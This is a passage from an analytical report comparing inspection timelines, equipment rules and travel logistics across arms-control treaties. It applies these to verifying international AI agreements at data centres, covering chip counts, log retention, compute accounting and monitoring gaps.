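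The inspected side also chose the navigation system, so Russia could use its own GLONASS satellites to confirm the location of its silos. The annex therefore banned both sides from deliberately interfering with the signals. An inspector could not have proved on the spot that Russia was obeying the ban, but the United States could also locate the silos from its own satellite photographs.

Radiation detectors required more elaborate rules. The inspected side used them to show that an object on a missile or bomber was not a nuclear weapon. A rigged detector could read zero beside a warhead, and one that recorded too much could reveal how a warhead was built. The approved instruments only counted neutrons, and the software in the Russian ones had only two modes, one for searching and one for counting over a set time.

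The two sides could agree to use the inspected side's detectors. In that case the inspecting side first received one of each model to buy or examine, along with design documents, and had 30 days to say whether it accepted the detectors. The inspected side then placed one to three sets at each point of entry. The inspecting side's experts could partly dismantle the sets, check them and seal them in tamper-proof containers.

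When a team landed, it chose one or more of these sets and had up to four hours to test them. To test a set, the team usually took two readings of natural background radiation, which had to differ by no more than 30% of their average. Readings of 40 and 50 would pass, because the difference of 10 is 22% of the average. Readings of 40 and 60 would fail, and the team would take a third reading.

If somebody had tampered with the containers of every set, the team could examine the detectors again. The team then had up to 12 more hours to name the site, so the delay gave the inspected side no extra warning of the destination. Under the CWC, by contrast, any delay over equipment gives the site more warning.

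### Storage at the point of entry

New START let a team leave equipment at the airport for the next visit, if the two sides agreed. The inspected side provided a secure room. It could also provide containers, which the inspecting side closed with its own locks and seals. Nobody could open the containers unless representatives of both sides were present.

Storing equipment near the sites reduced the freight inspectors had to bring. A team of ten with hand luggage could take a scheduled flight, while a team carrying neutron detectors and a small radioactive source to calibrate them would have had to meet the airline's dangerous goods rules. Storage could also shorten the check on arrival, since the inspected side had already examined the stored items when they entered the country.

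The main risk of storing equipment near the sites is that it spends months in a building the other government controls. Locks may delay an intruder, and seals only show that someone has been there. If a team finds broken seals, it must check the instruments again or work without them. Batteries also run down, calibration drifts, and the government can block access by claiming that the official with the key is ill. Storage near the sites therefore works best for cheap or simple items, while vital instruments travel with the team.

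The CWC makes no specific provision for leaving equipment in each member state. Placing the 6,000 kilograms from Cataldo's scenario at one airport in each of the OPCW's 193 member states would take almost 1,160 tonnes of equipment, nearly all of which would sit unused.

The OPCW instead keeps its equipment in a central store near The Hague. An OPCW vacancy notice for a job there lists on-call duties, particularly for challenge inspections and investigations of alleged chemical attacks. The staff can presumably have the equipment ready while the Executive Council deliberates. Airlines remain the weak point, as in Cataldo's scenario.

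Inspections under the CTBT would need much more equipment. Inspectors would have to search up to 1,000 square kilometres for traces of an underground explosion, living in a camp and using seismic sensors, radiation detectors and field laboratories. For an exercise in Jordan in 2014, the treaty's preparatory organisation used about 150 tonnes of equipment, 25 times as much as in Cataldo's scenario and enough to fill two large cargo aircraft.

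The organisation has since built up a store and training centre at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and packs equipment in containers that fit cargo aircraft. The treaty would give a team six days from the request to reach the point of entry. The organisers of the Jordanian exercise had about four years to prepare, so the exercise is a better guide to how much equipment a team needs than to how fast it could arrive.

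### Regional bases

An inspectorate can also keep equipment and staff in a friendly country nearby. This shortens the last flight without leaving anything under the inspected state's control. For the INF Treaty, American teams assembled at Rhein-Main Air Base at Frankfurt before flying to Moscow, and at Yokota Air Base near Tokyo before flying to Ulan-Ude.

The table shows the estimated flying time that several bases saved. The estimates are based on speeds of 800 kilometres an hour for jets and 500 for the propeller-driven transports that the UN commissions used, and they exclude stops. Headquarters means Washington for the American teams, New York for the UN commissions and Vienna for the IAEA.

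| Base | What it held | Flight from the base | Flight from headquarters | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhein-Main (INF) | Teams preparing for western sites, with their equipment | 2½ hours to Moscow | 9¾ hours | 7¼ hours |
| Yokota (INF) | Teams preparing for eastern sites, with their equipment | 4 hours to Ulan-Ude | 12½ hours | 8½ hours |
| Bahrain (UNSCOM) | A field office for assembling and briefing teams, and transport aircraft | 2 hours to Habbaniyah | 12 hours | 10 hours |
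| Larnaca, Cyprus (UNMOVIC) | A field office and transport aircraft | 2 hours to Baghdad | 12 hours | 10 hours |
| Baghdad (both commissions) | Resident inspectors, laboratories and vehicles | None | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Tokyo (IAEA) | Resident inspectors and instruments | None for sites in Japan | 11½ hours | 11½ hours |
| Toronto (IAEA) | Resident inspectors and instruments | None for nearby Canadian sites | 8¾ hours | 8¾ hours |

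These savings shorten an inspection only if the long flight would otherwise have delayed it. An American team could fly to Frankfurt before Washington announced the inspection, and the Soviet Union would learn nothing from the journey. Only the last leg then had to fit within the notice period. The team could also rest and check its equipment at the base, which matters when inspectors have to start work soon after landing.

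A base near one particular state is easier to watch. Iraq could expect an inspection whenever a team gathered in Bahrain, since UNSCOM had no other reason to assemble one there. Rotating staff regularly would have hidden some of the preparations, but an unusually large team would still have stood out.

The IAEA's offices in Tokyo and Toronto mainly support routine work in countries with many nuclear facilities. Inspectors based there can reach a plant at short notice without an international flight, and the host country has already dealt with their visas by accepting them as residents. An office makes little sense in a state that the agency visits twice a year, because it costs money whether or not anybody needs it, and its inspectors still have to fly to sites in other countries.

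A base inside the inspected state lets inspectors reach sites without crossing a border. UNMOVIC's inspectors could choose a site in the morning and drive there from Baghdad. Hans Blix, who led the commission, told the Security Council in February 2003 that it had carried out more than 400 inspections, all without notice. He said he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where the teams were going.

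An inspectorate can lose such a base overnight. UNSCOM withdrew its staff from Baghdad in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. Iraq kept UN weapons inspectors out for almost four years. UNSCOM could not use the equipment it had left behind, and the cameras monitoring Iraqi factories stopped providing evidence.

### Permanent monitoring posts

Inspectors who live beside a site don't need to travel there. From 1988, the INF Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to each keep up to 30 people at a missile plant in the other's country. The Americans watched the gates of a plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, and the Soviets monitored a plant at Magna, Utah. START I continued monitoring at Votkinsk and added other plants, including one at Promontory, Utah.

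Under the United States Department of State's *Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol*, a vehicle could leave the site once the monitors had finished the permitted checks on its contents. The monitors needed much more equipment than a visiting team. The START I lists included surveying instruments, water-sampling kits, computers and a photocopier, and the Soviet list also included a meter for measuring fence vibrations.

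Most of this equipment came by cargo aircraft under rules in the US State Department's *Procedures for Delivering and Examining Equipment and Supplies Transported by Inspection Airplanes*. At least ten days before a flight, the inspecting side's embassy had to supply an inventory giving the weight and dimensions of every pallet and the contents of every container. Escorts compared the cargo with the inventory, and both sides signed a list of what had arrived. If the examination took place at an airport, both sides sealed the repacked cargo for the onward journey and inspected the seals together at the plant. The monitors could watch whenever workers moved the cargo between vehicles.

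Ten days' notice would ruin a surprise inspection, but it did no harm here because the plant's managers already knew the monitors were outside. The rules could therefore give the inspected side plenty of time to look for hidden devices. Escorts could still impound equipment while the monitors were installing or using it, but they had to explain why. If the monitors disagreed, a joint document recorded both views.

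American monitors lived at the gate of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, but the two sides still disagreed about equipment. The plant made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed, and its first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The Americans brought an X-ray machine called CargoScan to tell them apart, but the Soviet side worried about how much the images would reveal of a missile it was entitled to build. In March 1990 it moved missiles out of the plant before the two governments had agreed on how to use the machine. The United States protested, and the governments settled the procedure afterwards. The monitors had by then been at the plant for well over a year, so agreeing on this one instrument took far longer than flying in from Frankfurt.

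The American post at Votkinsk closed when START I expired in December 2009, and New START did not provide for a new one. Instead, it required notice before new solid-fuelled missiles left the factory, and each missile carried a unique number that inspectors could read at the bases. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* attributes the changes in verification between the two treaties partly to a wish to reduce cost and complexity. A permanent post can record every missile that passes through one gate, while the numbers let inspectors follow missiles from base to base. Neither method can find an undeclared factory, so searching for one still requires a team that can travel.

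## How many hours each treaty allows from demand to arrival

A team that holds visas, a clearance number and approved equipment may still need days to reach a site. The treaties allow time for votes, notice, checks and talks, and the total time depends on which of these can happen at once.

### A formula for the journey

Three waits can begin as soon as the inspectorate receives a request. The team lands at the point of entry after the longest of them:

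Landing = the longest of *N*, *C* + *F* and *U* + *F*

*N* is the notice period, *C* is the time the inspected state takes to issue visas and clear the flight, *U* is the time the inspectorate needs to call up the team and find an aircraft, and *F* is the flight. Both *C* and *U* need the flight added because the team can't take off without its papers and its aircraft. After landing, the remaining times add up:

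Arrival at the site = landing + *E* + *P* + *R*

Here *E* is the check on entry, *P* is any part of the perimeter talks that continues after the check ends, and *R* is the journey to the site.

Suppose that 30 OPCW inspectors leave The Hague for a remote chemical plant on another continent. The figures are illustrative:

- The requesting state names the site at once, so the 12 hours' minimum notice under the CWC can start immediately.
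- Calling up the team, chartering an aircraft and loading it takes 10 hours. The flight takes 8 hours without a stop.
- Officials check the equipment in 5 hours, and the two sides agree on the perimeter in the meantime.
- The plant is 500 kilometres from the airport by road, which takes a bus 10 hours.
- With standing arrangements, the only clearance left is approval of the flight plan, which the Secretariat must file six hours before take-off. Without them, permission for the flight takes 72 hours and visas take 15 days.

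| Hours after the request | All standing arrangements | Standing visas but no clearance number | No standing arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period (*N*) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Clearances and flight (*C* + *F*) | 14 | 80 | 368 |
| Call-up and flight (*U* + *F*) | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Landing | 18 | 80 | 368 |
| Arrival at the plant | 33 | 95 | 383 |

Standing arrangements cut the journey from 16 days to less than a day and a half. A missing clearance number alone would add two and a half days.

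If everything else is in place, the landing time depends on how quickly the inspectorate calls up the team. Calling up the team in 6 hours instead of 10 would bring the landing forward to hour 14, but because of the flight plan, an even faster call-up would not bring it forward any further. Halving the notice period would not make the team arrive sooner, but it would let the Director-General name the site six hours later, though the flight plan would still show that a team was coming.

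In Cataldo's scenario, the notice period determined the landing time because the United States waited 20 hours before naming the site. D.I.R.E. received the notification at 4:00 a.m., so nobody could land before 4:00 p.m., and the advance team's flight was due at 4:20 p.m. The wait probably caused little delay, because the same airline's flight on the day of the request would have landed less than nine hours after the request, too soon for 12 hours' notice. A requesting state can therefore withhold the site's name until 12 hours before the landing of the first flight that the team could catch.

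### Before the team leaves

Some of the delay can come before anyone requests an inspection. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention urges members to try to resolve suspicions between themselves first, and gives the suspected state 10 days to answer. If the question goes through the Executive Council, the Director-General has 24 hours to pass it on and the Council has another 24 to return the answer, so the exchange can take 12 days. Members may skip this step, and a state that suspects hidden weapons has good reason to, since asking would alert the suspected state.

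The Director-General must acknowledge a request for a challenge inspection within one hour. He must also check immediately that it contains the required information and, if it does not, help the requesting state complete it. Preparations start only when the request is complete. Article IX does not limit the time for corrections, so an incomplete request could delay preparations by hours.

The Executive Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop an inspection, and under Article IX its deliberations "shall not delay the inspection process". If the requesting state names the site immediately, the Council's time and the minimum notice period can both end as the team lands. In the scenario, the Council met five and a quarter hours after the request, and its time expired more than eight hours before D.I.R.E. received official notice. Tucker's participants expected difficulty gathering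 the members because many of their representatives were based in Brussels, but the Council cannot stop an inspection if it fails to meet.

The CTBT reverses this default. At least 30 of the council's 51 members must vote for an inspection, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The council may take up to 96 hours from the request to decide, and the six days allowed for reaching the point of entry start at the same time. If the council used all its time, the inspectorate would have 48 hours left to move the team.

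After the CWC's Director-General sends the notification, the inspected state has an hour to acknowledge it. The later deadlines do not depend on its answer.

### From landing to access under the CWC

Under Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, the inspected state has 24 hours after the team lands to accept the requested perimeter or propose another that includes everything inside it. Talks at the airport must end by then even if the two sides still disagree, and the team must be at the perimeter within 36 hours of landing.

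That would leave 12 hours for the journey, so Part X allows the state to set off as early as hour 12, while the talks continue. If the site were 15 hours away by road, the bus would have to leave by hour 21.

If the two sides still disagree when they reach the site, they can keep negotiating there for up to 72 hours, after which the state's proposed line becomes final. Adding these 72 hours to the 36 for the journey gives 108, which is also the deadline for letting the inspectors in. A state could therefore take four and a half days to settle the line without missing a deadline. It would still be breaking its duty to give access "as soon as possible", but that is much harder to prove than a missed deadline.

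Declared facilities have far less time. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing. Declared weapons stores, former weapons factories and industrial plants must then admit the team within three hours, which the two sides use for a briefing and a discussion of the inspection plan. For declared laboratories and test sites that once developed chemical weapons, the limit is 12 hours. With minimum notice, inspectors can therefore be inside a declared factory 39 hours after the notification, while an undeclared one can keep them out for 120 hours.

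Negotiators set a longer limit for undeclared sites because their owners may need time to find maps and protect trade secrets. The OPCW already has a description of a declared plant, which has usually had inspectors before. The longer limit also gives more time to violators, who are more likely to be using undeclared sites.

The inspection itself may last up to 84 hours unless the state agrees to extend it. If the notice given is the minimum and every other stage takes the full time allowed, the inspection ends 204 hours, or eight and a half days, after the notification.

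### The treaties side by side

Under the INF Treaty's inspection protocol, as published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the inspecting side announced a visit before naming the site. The announcement gave the time when the team would name it, and for short-notice inspections it came at least 16 hours before landing. The team then named the site between four and 24 hours after its expected arrival, and the inspected side had nine hours to take it there. Inspectors coming to watch the destruction of missiles gave 72 hours' notice, since they had no need for surprise.

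START I kept the 16-hour notice period. Its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* (available from FAS) allowed inspectors up to 24 hours to name the site when checking updated data, and up to 48 hours during the first inspections, which established the initial counts.

The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires points of entry from which a team can reach any inspection area within 24 hours. The state has up to 36 hours to get the team there, which leaves 12 for checks and preparation. Formal notice is 24 hours, but the state receives the request, with the proposed boundaries of the area, within six hours of its submission, so it could know the area for more than a week before inspectors arrived.

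Security Council resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, gave UN inspectors in Iraq immediate and unrestricted access to any site. It set no notice period, and inspectors could stop traffic around a site to keep anyone from removing evidence.

The table combines the minimum notice with the latest permitted arrival. Where the inspecting side chose when to name the site, the totals include the longest wait it was allowed.

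| Inspection | Notice period | Latest arrival at the site after notification | Longest site warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWC, undeclared site | 12 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| CWC, declared facility | 12 hours | 36 hours | 36 hours |
| New START | 32 hours | 60 hours | 24 hours |
| START I, updated data, most sites | 16 hours | 49 hours | 9 hours |
| INF Treaty, short-notice inspection | 16 hours | 49 hours | 9 hours |
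| CTBT | 24 hours | 60 hours | About 180 hours, from the request |
| Iraq, resolution 1441 | None | No fixed limit | None |

The New START total of 60 hours consists of 32 hours' notice, up to four hours to name the site and up to 24 hours to reach it. A team that named the site on landing would have arrived within 56 hours of giving notice.

Which treaty is fastest depends on what the violator is hiding. Site warning time matters most when a state has missiles at dozens of bases, and it was shortest under the INF Treaty and START I, at nine hours. If the state has one secret plant, the time since notification matters instead. The CWC, which inspectors would use to look for such a plant, allows 48 hours to New START's 60, but that is still long enough to empty a small plant.

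The long warning under the CTBT does less harm because a state can't remove the cavity left by an underground explosion, but some of the other evidence fades. Aftershocks become rarer within days, and the radioactive gases that seep to the surface decay. Argon-37, one of the most useful of these gases, loses half its activity every 35 days.

In Iraq, the lack of a notice period mattered only once the inspectors had a base there. The Security Council adopted resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002, and the first inspections took place 19 days later, on 27 November, after Iraq had accepted the resolution and the inspectors had assembled their staff and reopened the Baghdad offices. From then on, Iraq had almost no warning before inspectors arrived at a site.

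### When an American owner refuses

Domestic legal procedures can take up part of the time before access. In the United States, the Justice Department must obtain a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection if the owner of a private facility refuses to admit the inspectors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, give the facility four hours to consent after it receives the notice.

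If an owner refuses access, there should still be time to find a judge. If American officials passed on the notice at once and the owner used all four hours, the Justice Department would have 116 hours left before the deadline for access. If officials waited until the team landed, the department would have 104. Tucker's participants noted that the government needs a separate warrant for each owner who refuses, so a site shared by three companies could require three. They also said that most other countries do not need a magistrate's approval.

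Getting the judge to sign the warrant could be harder. Under the CWC, the requesting state has to present only a concern about non-compliance and the information behind it. An American criminal warrant requires probable cause, meaning sworn evidence that makes a violation reasonably likely. Much of that evidence would have to come from the requesting state, which may refuse to reveal its intelligence sources, so a judge could deny the warrant even if the request is valid under the treaty.

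Part X partly covers this. It requires the greatest degree of access "taking into account any constitutional obligations" concerning property and searches, and a state that provides less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern by other means. A judge's refusal would therefore not automatically put the United States in breach, although other governments might see it as an exemption they had not obtained for themselves.

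The warrant rule does not cover US government facilities, so an inspection of a federal laboratory or an army depot could go ahead without an owner's consent. The delay would matter most if a private company were making a banned chemical, since its managers would learn of the inspection when officials asked for consent. Inspectors at the gates could watch for trucks, but personal cars leaving the site are exempt from search.

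Whether the United States may always use the full 108 hours is also in dispute. According to Tucker, the Defense Department regards them as an absolute right, while others point to the duty to give access as soon as possible. Under the Defense Department's reading, a government could keep inspectors at the fence for days even after a warrant was signed.

### How long real journeys have taken

INF inspections provide the largest body of experience with short deadlines. Between 1 July and 29 August 1988, American teams visited more than 100 Soviet missile sites to check the initial data, or nearly two a day. They could hardly have kept up that pace if their escorts had routinely missed the nine-hour limit. However, both governments wanted the treaty to work and had rehearsed at their own sites, so we can infer little from the results about a state that is trying to hide something.

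Exercises provide even less evidence about travel under the CWC. According to Tucker, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held trial challenge inspections by 2002, some with OPCW staff taking part. The British trials took place at government sites and focused on protecting secrets during a visit. In Cataldo's scenario, a shortage of seats delayed 30 inspectors. A team of about ten would have fitted on a single flight, so exercises of that size could not have exposed the problem.

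The workshop estimated that the initial briefing at the site generally takes about three hours, and that inspectors then need four to six hours to unpack, calibrate and test the mobile laboratory. It also estimated that they have to collect samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends to be sure of having results before they leave. A team that arrived without its equipment would therefore lose working time as well as travel time.

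In the scenario, the inspectors reached the edge of the complex 33 hours after the advance team landed, three hours before the deadline. If the last flight had been four hours late, D.I.R.E. could have met the limit only by driving some of the inspectors ahead of the others. Counting from the advance team's landing also helped the inspectors, because D.I.R.E. kept them out for the full 108 hours, and that period would have started almost 26 hours later if it had been counted from the last inspector's arrival.

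### Douma, April 2018

On 7 April 2018, an attack with a toxic chemical killed dozens of people in Douma, about 10 kilometres from the centre of Damascus. The OPCW announced on 10 April that it would send a fact-finding team, which Syria and Russia had also requested. The team reached Damascus on 14 April, a few hours after American, British and French air strikes on Syrian sites, and first visited Douma on 21 April.

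Syria and Russia blamed the delay on security. On 16 April, the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, reported that their officials had told the team of unresolved security issues and offered to bring 22 witnesses to Damascus instead. Russia also pointed to the air strikes and to the UN's security department, which had to approve the journey. On 17 April, the department sent staff to check two sites in Douma. They left the first because of a crowd and came under fire at the second, where an explosive also went off.

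Western governments suspected that Syria and Russia were using the time to remove evidence. The American ambassador to the OPCW said that Russian personnel might have tampered with the site, which Russia denied.

The shooting shows that the danger was real, and it explains the last four days of the delay well. Security explains the first three less well. The Syrian government took foreign journalists around Douma on 16 April, so it could escort outsiders there when it wanted to. The tour does not prove obstruction, since journalists accept risks that the UN does not let its staff take. But a government that controls the roads and escorts can make a place safe quickly or slowly, and inspectors will seldom be able to tell which it has chosen.

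Some evidence survived the delay. The team's samples contained chlorinated compounds, and in March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. But local people had buried the victims before the inspectors arrived, so the team could not examine the bodies.

A challenge inspection would have set firm deadlines for Syria, which the fact-finding mission did not. Those deadlines would have applied less clearly to Douma, because Article IX refers cases of alleged use to Part XI of the annex. Part XI requires the Director-General to explain any failure to send a team within 24 hours but sets no deadline for the team to arrive.

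Part X would have covered suspected production and storage sites, such as the Barzah research centre in Damascus, which the air strikes hit. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* questions the choice of one of the targets. If the coalition had made its request at noon on 8 April and named the site at once, inspectors on the shortest notice would have reached the perimeter by noon on 10 April and entered by noon on 13 April, before the strikes early the next morning.

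That timetable assumes that the team could have landed in Damascus within 12 hours. The fact-finding team arrived four days after the OPCW announced its mission. If challenge inspectors had also taken four days, they would have landed at noon on 12 April and reached the perimeter by midnight on 13 April, a few hours before the missile strikes. Syria could have kept them outside until midnight on 16 April, in which case the coalition would have had to postpone its strikes by almost three days to learn what the inspectors found in their first hours inside.

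## How much travel time an inspection of a computing site can tolerate

An agreement on AI would probably have to cover data centres, where developers run thousands of specialised chips. One use of these chips is *training*, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Some proposals would limit how many chips a state may run outside international monitoring, so an inspector would have to find and count them. Others would limit the computation that goes into one model, so she would have to learn what the chips have been doing.

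A site may have up to a day's warning before inspectors get in, as under New START, or up to five days', as under the CWC. Some evidence at a data centre would survive either delay, but some would be lost within the first minute.

### What is left after one, two and five days

A site's building, power supply and cooling plant stay in place for months or years. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that a site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for AI computing power, draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. It needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but usually has cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. The largest AI sites now draw hundreds of megawatts. In 2024 xAI built one for 100,000 H100s in 122 days, which was unusually fast.

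An inspector can therefore judge a site's size from its power and cooling as well after 120 hours as after 24, though she may learn little that satellites have not already shown. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis.

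Chips would take days or weeks to remove from a site. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 chips and weighs about 1.36 tonnes. A site with 10,000 of these chips has about 140 racks weighing 190 tonnes in total, somewhat more than the equipment that the CTBT's preparatory organisation took to Jordan. According to Nvidia, xAI began training 19 days after the first rack reached its new building, though not every chip was necessarily in place by then.

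Crews can remove racks faster than they install them. In December 2022, Elon Musk ordered Twitter's servers out of a data centre in Sacramento. Walter Isaacson reports in his 2023 biography of Musk that crews removed more than 700 racks, each weighing about 1.1 tonnes, in three days. The previous record at the building was 30 in a month. The haste left Twitter's service unstable for about two months.

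The table shows what would remain if crews started immediately and kept up the Sacramento pace of about 230 racks a day, with 72 chips in each rack. This is close to a worst case, because AI racks have cooling pipes and dense cabling that take time to disconnect.

| Evidence | After 24 hours | After 48 hours | After 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power supply and cooling | All of it | All of it | All of it |
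| Chips at a site that had 100,000 | About 80,000 | About 70,000 | About 20,000 |
| Chips at a site that had 10,000 | Possibly none | Possibly none | Possibly none |
| Running jobs, logs and weights | What the operator kept | What the operator kept | What the operator kept |

If the operator moved the chips out before inspectors arrived, it would still have to explain an empty hall with 10 megawatts of cooling, and it couldn't use the chips until another site had the power to run them. A count of chips depends most on when the team reaches the gates and can start watching the exits. Under rules like the CWC's, the team might then spend three days outside the fence, but that delay would give the operator less chance to remove chips than the first two days of travel.

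Software evidence can disappear in seconds. An operator can stop a job with one command, and the contents of the chips' working memory are lost when the power is cut. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under three minutes. Watching the site's gates wouldn't prevent this. The operator decides how long to keep logs, and some AI companies offer customers "zero data retention", meaning they don't store the customers' prompts.

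Cutting the journey from 120 hours to 24 could save most of the hardware evidence at a very large site, but almost none of the software evidence at a site of any size. A treaty could require the state to preserve its records as soon as an inspection is requested, but inspectors could not tell what was missing without something to compare the records with.

### Why missiles and chemical residues can wait

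Chemical weapons leave traces that their owner can't easily remove. In 1992, almost four years after an attack on Birjinni, a Kurdish village in northern Iraq, investigators took soil from the bomb craters. British government chemists found mustard gas and breakdown products of sarin in it. Nuclear material also persists. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

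Missiles leave fewer traces, but New START limited the missiles themselves, so an inspector only had to find and count them. They are also few and large, and the treaty barred moving them while the inspection team was on its way.

An agreement that capped the number of AI chips would resemble New START in this respect. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that checking such a cap requires only declarations of chips and a search for undeclared ones, not knowledge of what the chips compute. If moving racks were similarly frozen, a delay of a day or two would be tolerable.

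The comparison fails when the agreement limits how states use their chips. A finished training run leaves the chips, the building and the power supply as they were, so the site has no equivalent of contaminated soil. Inspectors also have no agreed measurement to make. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts inspecting missiles compare physical measurements with objective standards, but no such standards exist for detecting harm from AI in advance. The same chips can train either a medical model or a tool for cyberattacks.

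*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) similarly concludes that inspectors visiting a data centre can establish its size, but would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect unauthorised training.

### Collecting the evidence before anyone travels

If inspectors arrive too late to collect software evidence, monitors could collect it continuously, and inspectors could check the monitors instead. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes this after studying a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Inspectors employed by international organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

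Applying that measured ratio to AI is a judgement. The remote systems cited include the IAEA's cameras and seals and the CTBT's network of 337 monitoring facilities. They monitor nuclear material or detect explosions, and none has to tell one computation from another.

Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier might check an operator's declared computing jobs. The operator declares each job and gives the verifier a *hash* of its records, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters it. The hashes are held off site and reveal almost nothing, but the operator can't rewrite the records later without the verifier noticing. The verifier then has part of the declared work rerun on computers that both sides trust and compares the results.

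Detecting undeclared work requires a further step, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Electricity meters on the servers show how long the chips ran, and the declared jobs have to add up to that total. Ten thousand chips running for a 30-day month provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 could be waste or about 400 chips running full time on undeclared work.

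Inspections would then serve as a check on the meters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors read them on site under the owner's supervision, as the IAEA does with its own devices. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. These inspections can tolerate much more delay, because a broken seal should still be detectable five days later.

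The operator must keep the records for longer than it takes inspectors to notice a problem and reach the site. If the operator keeps them for a week and the inspectors need 120 hours to get in, the verifier has two days to spot the anomaly. With a 24-hour journey it has six. Keeping the records for a month would gain more time than any faster aircraft, and Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add around 0.01% to the cost of running a model. They nevertheless suggest a storage period of perhaps days, because the records may include medical data or state secrets.

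Monitoring also reduces the number of journeys needed to check hardware. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend checking locations remotely first, then using video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The method does not show what the chip is computing.

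Avellar and Grunewald also suggest moving the chips instead of the inspectors. The inspectorate would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If a tenth of the chips had been diverted, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96% of the time. If only one in a hundred had been diverted, the inspectorate would need to sample about 300 for similar confidence.

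### How much of this anyone has tested

Researchers have tested few of these methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. The operators in those tests were not trying to evade detection, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who were. Even 95% accuracy would be too low to trigger inspections automatically, since it would mislabel 50 of every 1,000 jobs. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detection by power use alone.

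Avellar and Grunewald rate remote location checks as highly as on-site inspections, but rate video inspections lower. These ratings are expert judgements. For the location checks, they cite one rudimentary prototype on H100s and software that Nvidia is still developing. They argue that return requests would be a small burden, based on a measured rate at which data centres already replace chips. In a study of 1,056 chips at one American centre, about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year.

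On-site inspections have weaknesses too. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of staging an inspection to hide that equipment had already been shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should read the machines' labels and also check that the machines work.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that cameras, meters, chip-level controls and reruns would together be enough to control known sites, with a complete shutdown as a last resort. They do not analyze legal and political obstacles. Baker and colleagues, however, think it will probably still be possible to circumvent the technical methods until research makes substantial progress, and that whistleblowers and staff interviews could provide some assurance sooner.

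Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that a few years of serious effort might change this. Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly expect in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most verification methods will need years of research, but they expect physical inspections to be possible immediately.

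The methods that are ready soonest therefore mostly check hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint monitoring of data-centre entrances as highly feasible within two years, but this would show only whether chips had come or gone. If states reached an agreement before they had trusted ways to monitor software, they could switch the chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort, with inspectors from rival states confirming that the hardware has no power. It would also stop the chips from doing useful work. A single visit would prove only that the chips were off that day, so the inspectors would have to leave seals or meters behind.

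### When the monitors go silent

Remote monitoring can stop at any time, as it did in Iran in 2021, when the IAEA lost access to its camera data. The verifier notices a lost signal at once, unlike a deleted log, but cannot tell what the chips are doing until inspectors arrive. The longer inspectors take to travel, the longer this gap lasts.

The harm a gap could do depends on the limit in the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that cap the computation for training one model, one at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a site would need to reach each cap from zero, assuming that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak.

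| Cap on training one model | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 69 hours | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 69 hours |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 9½ months |

Under the highest cap, a gap of 120 hours hardly matters. Under the lowest, a site with 10,000 chips could complete a prohibited run before inspectors got in, and one with 100,000 could do so within hours. These times would be shorter if the site had newer chips or the operator were continuing a permitted run already close to the cap. A shorter journey limits what the operator could do before inspectors arrive, even though they can't tell on arrival what was done.

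### Sites that nobody monitors

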